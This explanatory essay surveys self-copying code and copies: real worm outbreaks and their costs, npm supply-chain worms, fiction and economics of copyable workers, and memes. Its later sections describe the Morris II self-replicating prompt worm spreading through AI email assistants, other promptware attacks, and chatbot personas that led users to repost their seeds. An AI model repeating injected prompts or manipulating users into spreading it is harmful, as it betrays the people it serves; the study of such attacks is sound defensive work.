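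The publisher has since largely dropped that edition from the official timeline. GameLuster's *Future Imperfect* explains that in the current version, the Net goes down in 2025, and its security force spends three years trying to clear out Bartmoss's programs before giving up and sealing the access points. People build separate city networks instead. *The Maximum Mike Minute, 3/1/2019* (Gray, 2019), a publisher employee's report on an early version of the game, adds that companies hesitate to connect their servers even to these. The shortages in that world come instead from a war between corporations, which blocked ports, mined the seas, sank fleets and stopped global trade. Disconnection from the Net is a lasting effect of the DataKrash, but the game's designers evidently thought they needed a war to explain the shortages.

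### What real worms have cost

ILOVEYOU clogged mail systems around the world in May 2000 and overwrote pictures and other files. The research firm Computer Economics extrapolated from figures given by companies and put the cost at $8.75 billion, including cleanup labour and users' lost working time. Estimates of this kind can easily be too high, because people without email may still be able to do other work. In 2004, the US Congressional Research Service judged the methods behind worldwide estimates of cyber losses to be largely speculative.

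In May 2017, the ransomware worm WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the loss at $4 billion, mostly from interrupted business, while other estimates were in the hundreds of millions.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost to Britain's National Health Service show how much such figures depend on method. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department put the total cost at £92 million, including about £19 million for care lost during the attack. Nearly all the rest was for restoring and upgrading computer systems afterwards. Researchers at Imperial College London instead compared the number of patients hospitals treated that week with the number in normal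 weeks, and valued the difference at £5.9 million. Their estimate excludes the computer work, but the department's figure for lost care alone is still three times as high.

NotPetya appeared a month later and was much more destructive. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no practical way to unlock their files even if they paid. The US and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers put it into an update of an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. From there it spread through internal networks to the foreign offices of companies that did business in the country.

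The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Meanwhile, its staff handled much of the cargo by hand, and the chairman later said volume had fallen by only 20%. The worm had also wiped nearly all the servers that listed the network's users and their permissions, and Maersk had no separate backup of this information. One server in Ghana still had a copy because a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived.

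The usual figure for NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House didn't publish a calculation, but a rough check gives a similar figure. Six large companies (Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser) reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion. The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva found in research for the Federal Reserve that customers of the companies NotPetya hit lost about four times as much profit as those companies did. Adding four times $2.3 billion for the customers' losses gives a total of roughly $11 billion.

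The world economy produced about $81 trillion in 2017, so $10 billion was roughly one part in 8,000, or 65 minutes of output. ILOVEYOU's $8.75 billion, if the estimate is right, was a larger share of the smaller economy of 2000, about one part in 3,900. World output did not necessarily fall by these amounts, because a factory that loses a week's production may make up some of it with overtime, and the wages of the technicians who repair its computers count as output.

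These figures could mean that worms are an ordinary business cost, like storms. The most destructive one on record barely affected the world economy, and most of the companies it hit were working normally within weeks. But the figures could also reflect good luck, not just resilience. WannaCry's first wave largely stopped because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing that this would halt the worm. Maersk's recovery would have taken longer without the power cut in Ghana. Companies have also come to rely on more shared software since 2017, and a worm that spreads through it can reach thousands of them at once.

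### Shai-Hulud and shared packages

The Shai-Hulud worm, named after the giant sandworms of the *Dune* novels, first appeared in September 2025. It spreads through npm, a public library where JavaScript programmers publish packages of ready-made code. Packages use other packages, so an application may contain hundreds of them, most of which its programmers never chose.

The worm runs when someone installs an infected package. It collects passwords and digital keys from the computer and sends them to the attackers. If one of the keys lets its owner publish packages, the worm uses it to release infected versions of those packages, which other people then install. Most infected computers don't spread the worm because their users don't publish packages, but one person who publishes many can pass it on to thousands of companies. Because the worm inserts itself into other people's programs, it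 is as much a virus as a worm. Cohen's three conditions for unlimited spread are sharing code, passing it on and running it. npm depends on all three, so programmers could remove one only by giving up much of what makes npm useful.

In August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop spread from the account of a programmer who maintains keyv, a package for storing data. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported that the worm had infected more than 430 packages, including some associated with the delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. Microsoft explained that the worm could use one stolen key to quickly release infected versions of every package the key's owner could publish.

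The figure of two billion monthly installations overstates the possible damage. The packages keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache account for more than 80% of it, with about 550 million installations a month each. Their numbers are close because file-entry-cache uses flat-cache, which uses keyv, so one installation often fetches all three. Without this triple counting, the total is nearer one billion a month, or about 1.2 million an hour, and many of those are automated systems fetching the same code again. Only installations that fetched an infected release before its removal put anyone at risk, and many projects stay on older versions until a programmer decides to update.

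Even the number of infected packages is uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that the security company Aikido counted at least 868 packages and more than 1,380 infected versions. BTW Media reported that another company, StepSecurity, counted 444 packages but 2,212 versions. The companies probably used different rules about what to include. One count can't simply be a later update of the other, because Aikido found more packages and StepSecurity found more versions.

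ChainDrop also got past provenance, a defence that programmers had adopted against this sort of attack. Provenance is a signed record of which build system produced a package and from what source code. It helps when an attacker publishes a fake package from somewhere else, but if the worm controls the real build system, the signature is genuine. Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

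In October the worm got into a package from Tensorlake, a company that makes software for AI agents. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that this variant deletes the user's files if someone cancels the key it has stolen for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. People normally cancel a stolen key before cleaning up, which in this case destroys data. Cleaning up first gives the thieves longer to use the key.

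Old versions can come back too. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that a known Shai-Hulud payload had reappeared in four npm releases that September after 111 days without a sighting. Anyone who has saved a copy of a worm can release it again, so removing every infected package doesn't end the threat. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, argues that such attacks went from novel to ordinary within the year.

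The losses are hard to add up because Shai-Hulud mostly steals keys and leaves the machines running. A thief may not use a key until months later, and the result can look like an unrelated crime. In December 2025, for example, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, an app for storing cryptocurrency. The company traced the theft to a malicious version of its browser extension and said the attackers had probably obtained the keys to publish it from the Shai-Hulud outbreak a month earlier.

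So far the thefts have been modest and have had little effect on payments or production. But an attacker can replace a worm's payload without changing the part that spreads it. A worm with ChainDrop's reach and NotPetya's payload would destroy data at many companies that have nothing in common except the software packages they use.

### How much larger a loss could be

A rough formula shows what would turn a costly outbreak into an economic crisis:

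loss = output per week × share of output stopped × weeks stopped × share never made up

In 2017 the world produced about $1.56 trillion of goods and services a week. If a worm had stopped 1% of that for one week, and companies had later made up half of the lost production, the loss would have been about $8 billion, close to the estimate for NotPetya. Stopping 10% for eight weeks would have cost 80 times as much, or about $620 billion. A worm can stop more output when many companies use the same software, and the stoppage lasts longer when they lose their records and backups.

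In 2019, researchers in a Singapore-based project that included Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described a scenario in which ransomware arrives by email and forwards itself to everyone in the victim's contacts. In the scenario, it encrypts the data on 30 million devices within 24 hours and affects more than 600,000 businesses. The estimated loss ranged from $85 billion to $193 billion, depending on the version of the scenario. The higher figure was about 0.22% of a year's world output, nearly 20 times the share lost to NotPetya. Insurance would have covered about 14% of that larger loss.

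Lloyd's and Cambridge published a larger scenario in 2023, in which an attack disrupts a major financial payments system. They estimated that world output over five years would be $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion below what they would normally expect, across three levels of severity, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. The average is about 0.7% of five years of world output at the 2023 rate, and the worst case is about 3%.

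These amounts are so much larger than the cost of any real worm partly because payments connect nearly all businesses. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied this connection in 2020, using records of transfers between American banks. They assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a day but couldn't send any. Money would pile up at that bank, and others would run short. On average, the shortage would significantly affect 38% of the network, not counting the attacked bank. If the other banks then held on to their money, the unsent payments could exceed two and a half days of US economic output. Most of that would be delayed payment rather than destroyed wealth, and a central bank can lend to banks that run short.

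The scenarios show that a loss in the trillions is possible if an attack succeeds on the assumed scale. They are much weaker evidence that an attack will succeed on that scale, because their results depend largely on assumptions about reach and duration. NotPetya spread worldwide from one country's accounting software, and ChainDrop reached hundreds of packages from one programmer's account, so the assumptions about reach no longer seem far-fetched. The assumptions about duration are more doubtful. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped about 8.5 million computers at once, although it did not reproduce itself. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Most of them recovered within days, but the update had left their data intact.

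## When copies compete with people for work and ownership

Copies can harm people even when every computer works properly. If software can do someone's job and another copy costs little to run, the software's owner can offer the same work for less than that person needs to live on. People without wages may then have to sell what they own, until most property belongs to the owners of the copies or to the copies themselves.

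The fear that copies will compete with people for work and ownership depends mainly on copies costing almost nothing and using resources that people need. The copies don't have to hide, mutate or break into anything. They don't even have to reproduce without help, because employers have good reason to copy a cheap worker.

### Factories that nobody can switch off

In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories keeps delivering food and household goods to the survivors of a world war. The factories are using up the planet's raw materials, and the survivors want to take over production before the materials run out. They can't negotiate, because no people work in the network. When they smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. The factory finally responds when they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they made up, and sends a machine to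 find out what they mean. The machine can collect information, but it can't consider whether the factory should shut down.

The survivors then leave a pile of scarce tungsten where two factories compete for ore, and the factories go to war over it. The local factory ends up in ruins, but part of it still works deep underground and is shooting out metal seeds. Where a seed lands, tiny machines start building another factory.

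Dick's factories are obeying an order that nobody can now withdraw. Shoch and Hupp stopped the Xerox worm with a shutdown message they had built in, but the survivors have no such message to send. They also can't close the factories by refusing to buy, as customers could with an ordinary factory, because Dick's factories charge nothing and take the materials they need.

### Hanson's copyable lawyer

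In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen to wages if people could copy workers. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan a brain and run it as software before they learned to write an AI of human ability. He called this software an upload, also known as an emulation. Engineers could make one without understanding how the mind works, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding the program.

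Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her training but none of her possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy must start in debt for its hardware, as long as wages are high enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops agreeing only when wages have fallen to the lowest income she would accept.

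Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones could supply the whole market, because their copies would need no childhood or law school. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever. A large share of them would be copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

The wage can't stay below the cost of running a copy for long. That cost is roughly:

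cost per hour of work = (H/L + E) / (s × h)

Here H is the price of the hardware for one copy, L is the number of years it lasts, E is the cost of a year's electricity, h is the number of hours the copy works in a year, and s is its speed compared with a person's. Suppose the hardware costs $40,000, lasts four years and draws one kilowatt continuously, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the copy works 12 hours a day at human speed, it costs $10,876 a year, or about $2.50 per hour of work, ignoring interest, repairs and anything else the copy buys. If the same hardware ran the copy ten times as fast, the work a person does in an hour would cost about 25 cents.

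Hanson calculated that an upload with a brain made of molecular-scale mechanical computers could think roughly 260 times as fast as a person while using 16 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use $14 of electricity to do 260 years' worth of thinking. Nobody has built such a computer, but the argument already holds at $2.50 an hour.

If human lawyers charge $100 an hour, the first copy earns enough to buy another machine in about 33 days. Owners who spend all their earnings on more copies can double the number every 33 days and go from one copy to a thousand in 11 months. Growth slows as copies fill the market and the wage falls. At $10 an hour, a machine takes 11 months to pay for itself. At $2.50, it barely does so before it wears out, and a person who works 2,000 hours a year earns $5,000.

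The owners of the first copies gain the most at the start. Competition among owners then passes much of the gain to clients, who pay $2.50 for work that used to cost $100. If hardware is scarce, though, its owners keep the gain. For example, if there are so few machines that the wage settles at $50 an hour, each machine brings in about $218,000 a year after electricity, more than five times what it cost to build. The losers are people whose main asset is a skill the copies also have.

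Economists usually answer fears of this kind with comparative advantage. Even if copies are better at everything, people can still gain by specialising in whatever they do least badly, since a copy that does one job can't use the same hour for another. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

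Hanson expected the change to take time. Uploads might quickly learn what is in textbooks, but he thought people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so he expected janitors' jobs to last longer than programmers'. A large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work, but in contract law their uniformity could help them build a reputation.

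Hanson developed the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand people, the economy doubles in about a month, and ordinary people live off their investments. Econlib (2016) complained that the book's reasoning wasn't very rigorous, even assuming the technology exists. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that he put the odds of the forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. The interview treats the book more as a model than a prediction.

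The wage argument depends on few of the book's details. Its formula applies to any software that can do a whole job, not just a scanned brain. For an AI system, there may be no minimum standard of living to pay for, only hardware and electricity.

### One mind as cheap labour

In Hanson's example, the lawyer consents to each copy, and the copy earns a wage. Neither condition holds in "Lena" (2021), a short story by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm. It is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first working scan of a human brain, taken from the researcher Miguel Acevedo in 2031. The title refers to a model's photograph that engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

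People worldwide copy the scan and put it to work. It is popular because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative, while most other scans panic. The article explains in the same even tone how to keep a copy productive and how long it lasts before it deteriorates. Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but it is too late to recall them. The copies eventually lose value because their knowledge of the world goes out of date.

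Hanson had already warned that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies, and he expected uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security" for that reason. "Lena" adds that the people exploiting copies needn't be criminals. In the story, the work is routine and the users think of MMAcevedo as a tool.

Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, reads the story as being about dehumanisation and automation, and compares the scan with generative AI models. The economics are similar, since a company trains a language model once and then runs as many copies as it has hardware for, and each session starts fresh from the same weights. The comparison is weaker on what makes “Lena” horrifying, because Acevedo's copies are plainly people, and nobody knows whether a language model can suffer.

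### Selection against leisure and art

Hanson argued that falling wages would also change which minds are common. Uploads who accepted the lowest pay would agree to the most copies and soon make up most of the population. Investors would speed this up by lending to the candidates most likely to repay. Hanson expected that over many rounds of copying, uploads would give up "frills" that didn't contribute to productivity. They might also come to regard the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a party. He didn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because a family that copied itself recklessly would run out of money and fall behind thriftier ones.

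In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described two ways competition could eliminate what people value while technology kept improving. In one, uploads replace parts of their minds with more efficient standard modules until nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious, but the successful ones do only repetitive work.

Bostrom considered the objection that evolution produced music, humour and art in the first place. One explanation is that these activities advertise abilities that are hard to fake, such as intelligence or spare energy. But a copy could prove its ability with less effort, for example by showing a test score or the work record of an identical copy. Activities that had been worth the effort as advertising would then become a waste of time.

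Some leisure might survive because tired workers make mistakes. Copying weakens this reason for leisure too, since an employer could save a copy of a worker who has just returned from a holiday and start each day's work from that copy. *The Age of Em* describes many copies that end after finishing a task of a few hours.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on free competition continuing for a long time. He thought people could prevent the outcome only by controlling their own evolution, which would require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so this remedy has its own dangers. Limiting or taxing copying would be less drastic, but Hanson pointed out that without international agreement, a country that forbade uploads would only delay them until another country made them.

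### Companies that run themselves

A low wage matters less to someone who owns shares, land or machines. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is about how people might lose those as well. It follows three generations of one family through the 21st century, beginning with Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away.

In an early chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), Macx creates more than 16,000 companies without employees. Each has three other companies as its directors and is a director of three more. Each runs a script, and the instructions it receives include orders to pass instructions on. Within days, the number of companies doubles about six times, to 1,048,575. When his wife's divorce lawyer pursues his assets, the lawyer's side automates too, and a new lawsuit arrives every 16 seconds. Macx puts the rights to a huge music collection into the network of companies,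 where each song changes owner about 20 times a second, too fast for anyone to sue the current owner.

British law would block this scheme because it requires every company to have at least one human director. But a person who signs whatever the software proposes would satisfy the rule, and the same person might direct thousands of companies.

Macx tells an Italian politician, Gianni Vittoria, that people will be "obsolete as economic units" within a couple of decades, and that he wants to make everyone rich before then. Vittoria replies that companies without people are good only as long as they don't direct what people do, and Macx answers that markets already do that.

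Decades later in the story, Stross has capitalism give way to Economics 2.0, a set of algorithms that allocate resources better than markets do. Those who don't adopt it become poor. A small kingdom near Jupiter that belongs to Macx's daughter Amber switches too late and goes bankrupt. Uploaded entrepreneurs had expected a boom, since they could copy themselves and run faster than real time, but their work became "a permanently deflating commodity". Retraining doesn't help. Amber's son Sirhan compares it to retraining as a seagull, and anyone who adds the extensions needed to take part stops being a conscious person and becomes a record of bids and requests.

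The successful minds, which one character calls the Vile Offspring, dismantle Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon to build computers. They leave Earth alone at first, like a historic building in an industrial park. By the end of the novel most of humanity has died.

Marszalski points out in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that economic thinkers from the mercantilists to Marx and Keynes assumed that an economy exists to satisfy human needs. Economics 2.0 has no such purpose. Stross never explains how its algorithms work, so the novel can't show that they would beat a market. But the novel does point to a weakness in Hanson's advice to prepare for falling wages by buying shares in many companies, because Sirhan says that an unaltered human can't even know how to invest in Economics 2.0.

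An index fund avoids that difficulty because its owner doesn't need to understand the companies in it. But people spend part of what they earn. Suppose companies run by AI reinvest everything and grow by 30% a year, while a family spends half its returns and its savings grow by 15%. After 20 years the family has 16 times as much money, but its share of total wealth has fallen by more than 90%. Hanson accepted this outcome and told people who didn't want many copies to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

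Whether the family is better off depends on what it wants to buy. Manufactured goods and advice would probably be cheap. The supply of land is fixed, so its price might rise with total wealth, which in this example has grown 190-fold. If it did, the family could afford less than a tenth of the land it could have bought at the start. The family would also depend on courts to protect its shares against far richer owners.

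### An economy that stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose this protection without any AI rebelling. They say economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, each company and government has an incentive to rely on people less, and people then have less to bargain with.

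People still have votes and legal rights, but these may weaken too. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. They also think losses in one area can spread to others. For example, companies with large profits from AI can influence laws, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment can influence what voters ask for.

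Critics can reply that people would begin this process owning nearly everything and controlling every government, and could use obedient AI systems to warn them where it was heading. That is a good reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable, but it is less reassuring if companies and countries ignore the warnings for fear of falling behind each other. The argument is hard to test in advance because the early steps would look like ordinary automation and would make many people richer.

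### Property, scarce skills and taxes

Most versions of this fear assume that copies will eventually have interests of their own. If copies remain property and obey their owners, people still own everything the copies produce, and the conflict is between people who own copies and people who don't. Hanson thought uploads would make the economy richer, so that almost everyone could be better off. To see what that would take, imagine 100 households that all earn the same wages. Ten of them own all the capital and split the income from it equally. Copies then double total income and push wages to zero.

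| Yearly income | Before copies | After, without a tax | After, with a 30% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 10 owning households | 460 | 2,000 | 1,460 |
| Each of the other 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The total has grown so much that, with the tax, nobody is worse off than before and the owners still have more than three times their old income. Hanson also preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, but he noted that governments often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone. He also found it awkward that, if uploads count as people, such a tax takes money from very poor workers and gives it to comparatively rich people. He thought that especially heavy taxes, or treating uploads as property, could provoke a revolt, and recommended integrating them into society instead.

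People may also keep some kinds of work. Audiences still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have been stronger for decades. Clients may want a human judge or nurse, and physical jobs need robots as well as software. If copies make other things cheap, people will have more to spend on such work, which could raise its pay. But people who have lost jobs elsewhere will be looking for the same work. Its pay therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the number of applicants, and on whether potential customers have any income.

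### Jobs and computing capacity in 2026

The supply of copyable labour is growing quickly. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated how much work the AI chips sold so far could do if they ran agents. The total grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running agents. At that rate it doubles about every five and a half months, though Epoch expects growth to slow. The number of human workers in the world grows by roughly 1% a year.

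An agent that can do nine-tenths of a job won't necessarily displace workers, because it still needs a person to do the rest. That person may become more valuable, since each hour of their work now completes ten times as much. Hanson's wage argument applies only once copies can do the whole job.

So far, AI's effect on employment appears concentrated among young workers. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Hanson's expectation that copies would learn faster from books than from colleagues, since book-learning is most of what new graduates offer. Other causes could contribute, such as companies hiring less after overhiring in earlier years.

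The study is much weaker evidence for the later stages of the argument. It concerns AI systems that companies choose to run, and it measures employment, whereas Hanson predicted that pay would fall towards the cost of computing. A company can stop hiring beginners and still pay its experienced staff well. This may not last, because other people or AI systems will have to learn the experienced staff's work before they retire.

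## Text that copies itself through people and AI assistants

Novelists have also imagined code that runs on people and changes what they believe, say or remember. A mild early case is the jingle in Alfred Bester's novel *The Demolished Man* (1953). The book is set in the 24th century, when telepaths work for the police, and a businessman named Ben Reich can't plan a murder without one of them reading his thoughts. He gets a songwriter to supply a tune so catchy that it repeats in his head and drowns out the plan. The jingle takes up Reich's attention without changing what he believes, and anyone who hears him hum it may catch it too.

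### *Snow Crash* and *Glasshouse*

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), the brains of ancient Sumerians obeyed certain spoken formulas directly, as a computer runs a program, and priests ran the society by reciting them. A man named Enki ended this with a counter-formula, the nam-shub, which stopped people from understanding Sumerian. They developed many separate languages instead, which is the novel's explanation for the story of the Tower of Babel.

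In the novel's near future, the media magnate L. Bob Rife wants to make people programmable again. He spreads a virus called Snow Crash as a drug and through infected blood at a chain of churches. Hackers can also catch it just by seeing an image, because they are used to reading binary code. One hacker opens the image file, which crashes his computer and damages his brain. Rife controls thousands of refugees on a huge raft of ships until the hacker Hiro Protagonist recovers the nam-shub and an ally reads it aloud.

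In *Technophobia!*, a study of fear of technology in science fiction, Dinello (2005) reads the virus as a symbol of technology that turns people into automata. The literary critic Walter Benn Michaels objected that a body doesn't have to understand a virus to catch it, so if words work like viruses, their meaning no longer matters. This describes Rife's formulas well, because his victims can't disagree with them as they could with an argument. Flashing images can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, but nobody has found an image or a sentence that installs instructions in a brain.

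Charles Stross's *Glasshouse* (2006) avoids this problem by having the code run on a machine that rebuilds people. In the 27th century, people travel, heal injuries and change bodies by using assembler gates. As a review in Strange Horizons explains, a gate takes a person apart down to the atoms, maps them and puts them back together. A worm named Curious Yellow, which Kirkus Reviews calls "memory-deleting" and "mind-controlling", infects the gates and spreads in three steps:

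1. An infected gate deletes some of a traveller's memories, especially of history, and puts a copy of the worm in the traveller's communications implant.
2. When the traveller reaches a clean gate, they feel compelled to type in commands that open it to the worm.
3. The new gate loads the worm from the implant and starts editing other travellers.

Cutting the connections between gates wouldn't stop this worm, because its victims carry it from one gate to another. Resistance fighters defeat it by rewriting it as a kind of immune system, but several dictators then use altered versions to control their populations. Stross took the worm's name from a real design study by the programmer Brandon Wiley, which described how copies of a worm could coordinate.

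Curious Yellow can censor a whole civilisation because nearly everyone passes through the same kind of machine. A person may not notice that a memory is missing, because the evidence that there was something to remember went with it.

### Memes and the objection that people don't copy

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for an idea, phrase or habit that people copy from one another. His examples included tunes, catchphrases and fashions. He argued that memes compete for people's attention and memory, so the ones people repeat become common, whether or not they are true or useful. Dawkins quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey as saying that someone who plants a fertile meme in his mind will "literally parasitize" his brain. Dinello uses the passage to connect memes with *Snow Crash*.

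The main objection is that people usually rebuild ideas rather than copy them. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, English readers who retold a Native American story from memory changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing. If each retelling keeps 90% of the original details that survived the previous one, only about 12% are left after 20 retellings.

Still, some stories and customs stay much the same for centuries. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that this stability doesn't prove that they are copied, either. For B to be a copy of A, he wrote, A must help to cause B, B must resemble A, and B must get the features they share from A. Laughter may not meet the last condition. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

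Dawkins replied to critics with the example of a child learning to fold a paper boat. If the teacher folds a corner slightly crookedly, the child still understands that the corner should meet the middle, and shows the next child a straight fold. Dawkins concluded that children pass on the instructions accurately even when they don't copy the teacher's boat exactly. Sperber answered that the child infers the instructions rather than receiving them. She draws on what she sees and what she already knows about people's intentions, so part of the information comes from her.

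Sperber's answer is convincing for most of culture, and it explains why the comparison with code is weak. In von Neumann's terms, people build well but copy poorly. They copy more accurately when the exact words matter, as in prayers and chain letters. Forwarding a message electronically copies it perfectly, but a person still has to choose to forward it.

### Prompts that AI assistants pass on

An AI assistant can interpret a text as instructions and also reproduce it word for word. It therefore serves as both builder and copier, and the comparison between text and code becomes literal. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, used this to build a worm made of ordinary language. (The lead author is Stav Cohen, not the Cohen who proved that no virus detector is perfect.)

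They call the text an adversarial self-replicating prompt. Let G be a language model, x the prompt, w and y whatever text surrounds it, and ‖ the joining of texts. The model then does the following:

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The model's output contains the prompt, along with whatever else the attacker wants, such as private information or propaganda. An ordinary prompt is code that makes a model produce data, but this one makes it produce more code. The model can copy the prompt directly from its input, as a practical virus copies its own file, so the prompt doesn't need the indirect method of the 31-character Python program.

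Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II because students at Cornell had created both it and the 1988 original. They tested it on an email assistant they had written themselves, running on virtual machines on their laptops, and used their own emails. It spread in two ways:

- The assistant stored incoming mail and looked up relevant old messages when it drafted a reply. A message containing the prompt stayed in the store until the assistant retrieved it. The model then repeated the prompt in the reply, along with personal data, and the recipient's assistant stored that reply in turn.
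- An image attachment contained a hidden prompt. It led the model to classify the message as one the assistant should forward, so it spread immediately.

Neither method required the recipient to click on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both still depend on the assistant automatically storing, retrieving and processing hostile text. It also describes a later version of the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one setup, about one in five assistant-generated messages compromised a new assistant.

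That figure allows an estimate of how fast such a worm would spread. If each infected assistant sent ten messages a day that drew on the poisoned store, all to people with similar assistants, it would infect two new assistants a day at first, and the number of infected assistants would double about every eight hours. The speed depends heavily on how many people let similar software answer their mail. If only one recipient in ten had a vulnerable assistant, the number would double every three and a half days, and the worm would die out if people removed copies within five days on average.

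Defenders have some advantages they lacked against Code Red. If most assistants rely on a few companies' models, each company can change its model for all its customers at once, without waiting for them to install a patch. A filter can also check whether outgoing messages repeat instructions from incoming ones, although ordinary forwards and quoted replies repeat text too. The simplest precaution is to have the assistant write drafts and let a person send them. The assistant can then no longer pass on what it receives, which removes one of the three conditions for unlimited spread in the 1987 paper on viruses. However, users lose much of the time the assistant would have saved them.

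Later demonstrations went beyond home-made email software. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists Prompt Infection, which spread among AI agents working together, and AgentHopper, which targeted coding assistants. ZombieAgent, from January 2026, reached ChatGPT through an email or a file and could persist without the assistant retrieving the original message. These cases show that the method works on several kinds of product, but not that such a worm has ever spread widely among the public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the same caveat about Morris II.

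A self-replicating prompt could also censor information, as Curious Yellow does in *Glasshouse*, but on a smaller scale. Many people read an assistant's summaries instead of the original messages. If a prompt made the assistant leave out every mention of some subject, these readers would know less about it and have no reason to notice the gap. Unlike Stross's travellers, they could still open the originals.

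### Chatbot personas and the users who repost them

In 2025, some people began passing text between chatbots by hand. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described ChatGPT personas that claimed to have "awakened" and talked obsessively about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. A typical case began when a user pasted in a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona. The user became convinced that the persona was someone worth helping, and posted its manifestos on Reddit along with new seeds for others to try. Some users also wrote "spores", longer files that define a particular persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

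These seeds work much like chain letters, except that the model builds them and the user copies them. They fall outside the definition of self-reproducing code because a person makes each copy. Some users noticed their role. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one who wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found only a few full transcripts. People who post about an awakened chatbot aren't a random sample of chatbot users, so the cases can't show how common the pattern was or how often it harmed anyone. Lopez thought most of these personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, but many cases were fairly benign. The closest thing to an experiment was an informal trial of a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, where about half the attempts produced the right kind of persona.

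It is also doubtful how much copying contributed to the personas. Lopez believed that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that other people's chatbots had given them the same private insights. As in Sperber's example of laughter, a seed may set off a persona that the model already tends to produce, and two personas then resemble each other because they come from the same model. The timing also supports this explanation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after an update to ChatGPT on 27 March. Exponential growth can also look sudden, but a change that reached every user at once is a simpler explanation.

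The spores are better evidence of copying because a persona that continues on another company's model must get at least some of its character from the text.

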